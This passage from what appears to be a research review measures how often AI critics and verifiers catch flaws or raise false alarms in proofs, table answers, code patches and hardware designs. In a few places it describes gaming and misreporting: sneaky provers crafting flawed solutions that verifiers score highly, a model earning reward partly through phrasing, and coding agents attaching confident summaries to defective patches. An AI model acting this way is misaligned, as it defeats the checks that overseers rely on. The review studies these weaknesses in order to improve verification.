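Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do not report flaw recall and false alarms separately, but both can be estimated for the verifier trained on PRM800K. Its average accuracy of 57.0% on the olympiad attempts and the high acceptance rate mentioned earlier imply that it rejected only about 25% of the flawed attempts and wrongly rejected about 11% of the correct ones.

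Prompted models also approved flawed steps in hard proofs. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved a step in which Gemini had claimed a general result after proving it for a single input, and another in which Claude had split a proof into cases and left one out. More reasoning helped some models. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6.

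Critics can also raise more false alarms on harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The review doesn't specify whether that verifier had special training.

### A stronger or different generator

In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to catch simple slips in answers about tables, such as skipping a row or reading the wrong column. In one answer, a model mistook an entry in the "Organization" column for the name of an award. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 3.7's judgements, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. It trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of questions, WTQ.

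The team then used the critic on two more generators and two more sets of questions. Whenever the critic rejected part of an answer, the generator wrote that part again, up to eight times. The table shows how far this reduced the share of answers containing a slip. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, for example, the share fell from 14.0% to 10.1%, a 28% reduction.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 4 Scout |
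|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 28% | 34% | 21% |
| TableBench | 12% | 31% | 12% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 7% | 21% | 7% |

Changing the generator affected the critic's usefulness less than changing the questions did. The critic helped the unfamiliar Distill-Qwen more than the generator it had trained on, but it helped every generator less on financial reports. The critic's own limitations may only partly explain the smaller gains, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, when shown the correct answer, improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 0.4 points on FinQA, compared with 1.8 on WTQ.

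Across all nine combinations, the critic's average F1 score for detecting slips rose from 69.5 before training to 78.2 after. Half of the test passages contained a slip, so a critic that flagged every passage would have scored 66.7. The trained critic's score could mean that it caught 70% of the slips and wrongly flagged 9% of the other passages, or that it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 48%. Yang and colleagues do not report which is closer.

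The remaining evidence on generators mostly comes from prompted models. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. Both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, although GPT-5 had written more solutions that were fully correct. A generator's overall strength therefore only roughly predicts how hard its errors are to catch. Strength can still make a large difference. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's.

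Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked whether weaker models can review a stronger model's code. They had GPT-5.4 write patches for reported problems in open-source Python projects, then prompted six older or smaller models to accept or reject each patch. One patch was supposed to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than True or False. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value was in (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still passed.

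The reviewers saw an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements, and possible omissions that nobody had verified. On 122 patches, 90 of them defective, no reviewer's rejection rate was more than ten percentage points higher for defective patches than for sound ones. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rejected 70% of the defective patches and 75% of the sound ones, while a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters rejected 28% and 19%.

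Once Guo and colleagues showed the reviewers the results of the projects' official tests, two of the six judged all 122 patches correctly. But those same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers mainly had to accept the answer they were given. One of the six still rejected 47% of the sound patches.

A real reviewer would have to produce its own evidence. The team therefore built a system that looked for errors a patch had introduced and wrote a new test for the requested behaviour, keeping the test only if the original program failed it. Unresolved patches went to the small Llama model. The system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the sound ones, and 19 of these 21 false alarms came from the Llama model. Passing a generated test was only weak evidence that a patch was correct, since 30% of the patches that passed were correct, compared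 with 26% of all the patches.

### A new subject

Evidence that training carries over to a new subject is limited. CriticGPT found problems in general text after training on code, but the team did not compare it with an untrained critic. The table critic helped less on financial reports. Recchia and colleagues have built suitable test data, with experts' notes on errors in surgery, US law and Lojban, an artificial language, but they tested only general models, which they prompted but did not train.

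Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a prompted GPT-5.6 model as an auditor on several subjects. It first read short Python functions written by a Claude model. Of these, 110 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both. The auditor caught 10.7% of the defective functions in one reading. When it read each function eight times and a single objection was enough to reject it, the auditor caught 30.0% of the defective functions but also rejected 16.0% of the correct ones.

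The auditor then read scientific programs. When the prompt included the whole research problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of the false alarms were objections that a program for one step didn't solve the entire problem. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on the step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. On data with inserted faults, it caught 65 of 140 and flagged 2.9% of the clean items. Both the work and the errors differ between subjects, so the effects of each can't be separated, but only the prompt can explain the change between the two runs on scientific code.

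Recall on ordinary code also depended on the prompt and on which objections counted. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised recall by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7. A stronger Claude model caught only about 4% of the defective functions when Dong counted only objections serious enough to block the code. When any objection counted, it flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones, so it had often raised a concern but rated it minor.

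Some misses may not be failures of the auditor. Dong had two AI raters examine 57 defective functions that none of the first three groups of auditor readings had flagged. The raters agreed that for 44 of them, the written task didn't specify the behaviour the hidden test required. A person with the same instructions might have missed those too. The raters made this judgement after the results were in, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

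### Natural errors after training on inserted ones

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their table critic on errors that a rule-based program had inserted. This version improved when either the generator or the questions matched its training. On the least familiar material, including financial reports and Llama 4 Scout's answers, it did worse than before training, while the critic trained on natural errors improved throughout. The team suspects that the critic trained on inserted errors had learned their peculiarities. Self-Play Critic, which trained on planted wrong steps, also caught fewer errors in long reasoning than before training, but the style of the answers had changed too.

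Inserted errors can make a test too easy even for a model with no special training. In the matched hardware designs mentioned earlier, Mahmud's prompted reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often as inserted ones. Their false alarm rates were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%, as expected, since the correct designs were identical. A benchmark built from inserted bugs would therefore have shown only about a third of the reviewers' miss rate on natural bugs.

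Natural bugs also need checking. Six of the designs that Mahmud first collected as buggy were sound and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator worked. They made up half of the apparent misses until he removed them.

The same caution applies to AceMath-7B-RM, the unusually strict reward model mentioned at the start. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the wrong answers the model reliably rejected were deliberate corruptions. Its strictness towards correct answers is real, but it might accept natural mistakes more often than that test suggests.

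### The same model can lean either way

Mahmud's full benchmark contains 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy, for the same specification. Twelve general models judged each design separately, without running it. Across 1,368 judgements of buggy designs and 1,368 of correct ones, they missed the bug 59 times and rejected a correct design 325 times. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. When models rejected correct designs, they misapplied rules of the hardware language or invented requirements about timing and coding style that the specification didn't contain.

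This is the opposite of the lean towards approval that general models showed on Hard2Verify and on graduate-level proofs. The difference is not just a matter of which models took part. GPT-4.1, without special training as a critic, appears in three of the studies:

| What GPT-4.1 judged | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of olympiad solutions (Pandit and colleagues) | 14% | 2% |
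| Hardware designs (Mahmud) | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4's patches, from the changed code alone (Guo and colleagues) | 27% | about 0% |
| GPT-5.4's patches, with unverified notes | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4's patches, with official test results | 100% | 0% |

The third row comes from a smaller set of 32 patches, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. When given a list of possible omissions, a reviewer that had accepted nearly every patch rejected most of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that approves too much in one job will do so in the next.

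A critic's accuracy also depends on how the prompt asks it to reply. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 replies, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for instance, approved a circuit and then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." Asking for the reason first, with an instruction to trace the logic, raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 points. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%, mostly because it gave fewer false alarms.

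Mahmud tested the two changes separately on those three models. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking a model to trace the logic *after* its verdict produced replies three times as long and lowered accuracy by a point. Taking the majority verdict from five replies by the same model didn't help either, because all five agreed more than 90% of the time.

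A reviewer can reject a buggy design for the wrong reason, so two AI judges compared the reviewers' explanations with the actual defects, and a third settled disagreements. In 94% of the correct rejections, the reviewer identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception, flagging 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explaining only 41% of them.

Models still often accept errors in other settings. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model-based verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also finds that specialised verifiers are more accurate than general models but tend to reject correct answers in an unfamiliar form. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models objected to 49% of recommendation requests that rested on a faulty premise and 0.55% of those that did not. Because these were users' requests rather than answers for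 review, a model might have noticed a fault without mentioning it.

### What "confident" means in these tests

One hope is that trained critics will resist wrong answers that are confidently worded. None of the tests above measures this directly, because none compares confident and hesitant versions of the same wrong answer.

The closest experiments, the prover-verifier attacks, don't measure the effect of tone separately. They count a solution as "convincing" if the verifier gives it a high score. A sneaky prover could achieve that with an assured tone, a well-hidden error or an odd phrase that happens to raise the score. Later verifiers were harder to fool, but that doesn't show that they had learned to ignore tone.

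Guo and colleagues mention that coding agents attach confident summaries to defective patches. They gave their reviewers different kinds of evidence but did not vary how confident the summaries sounded. On Hard2Verify, all three generators were told to write formal, exam-style proofs, so most solutions probably sound equally confident.

There is better evidence that wording in general affects verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained against a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. The reward model evidently rewarded phrasing as well as reasoning, though rephrasing changes much more than tone. The review also shows that some judges accept answers that have no content.

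Researchers could easily test whether confident wording makes a critic miss errors. Suppose a proof contains the step "f is continuous on the open interval (0, 1), so it has a maximum there." This is false, since f(x) = x has no maximum there. Researchers could write one version of the step that begins with "Clearly" and another that begins with "I think", keep everything else the same, and do the same with a correct step. If a critic caught the false step less often in the "Clearly" version, tone would be affecting its flaw recall. The correct steps would show whether the critic had become worse at telling correct steps from false ones or just more willing to approve anything that sounds confident.

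Ordinary test sets can't replace this experiment. If generators hedge more when they are wrong, a critic can do well on average by treating hedging as a sign of error, but still miss the errors that a generator states with confidence.
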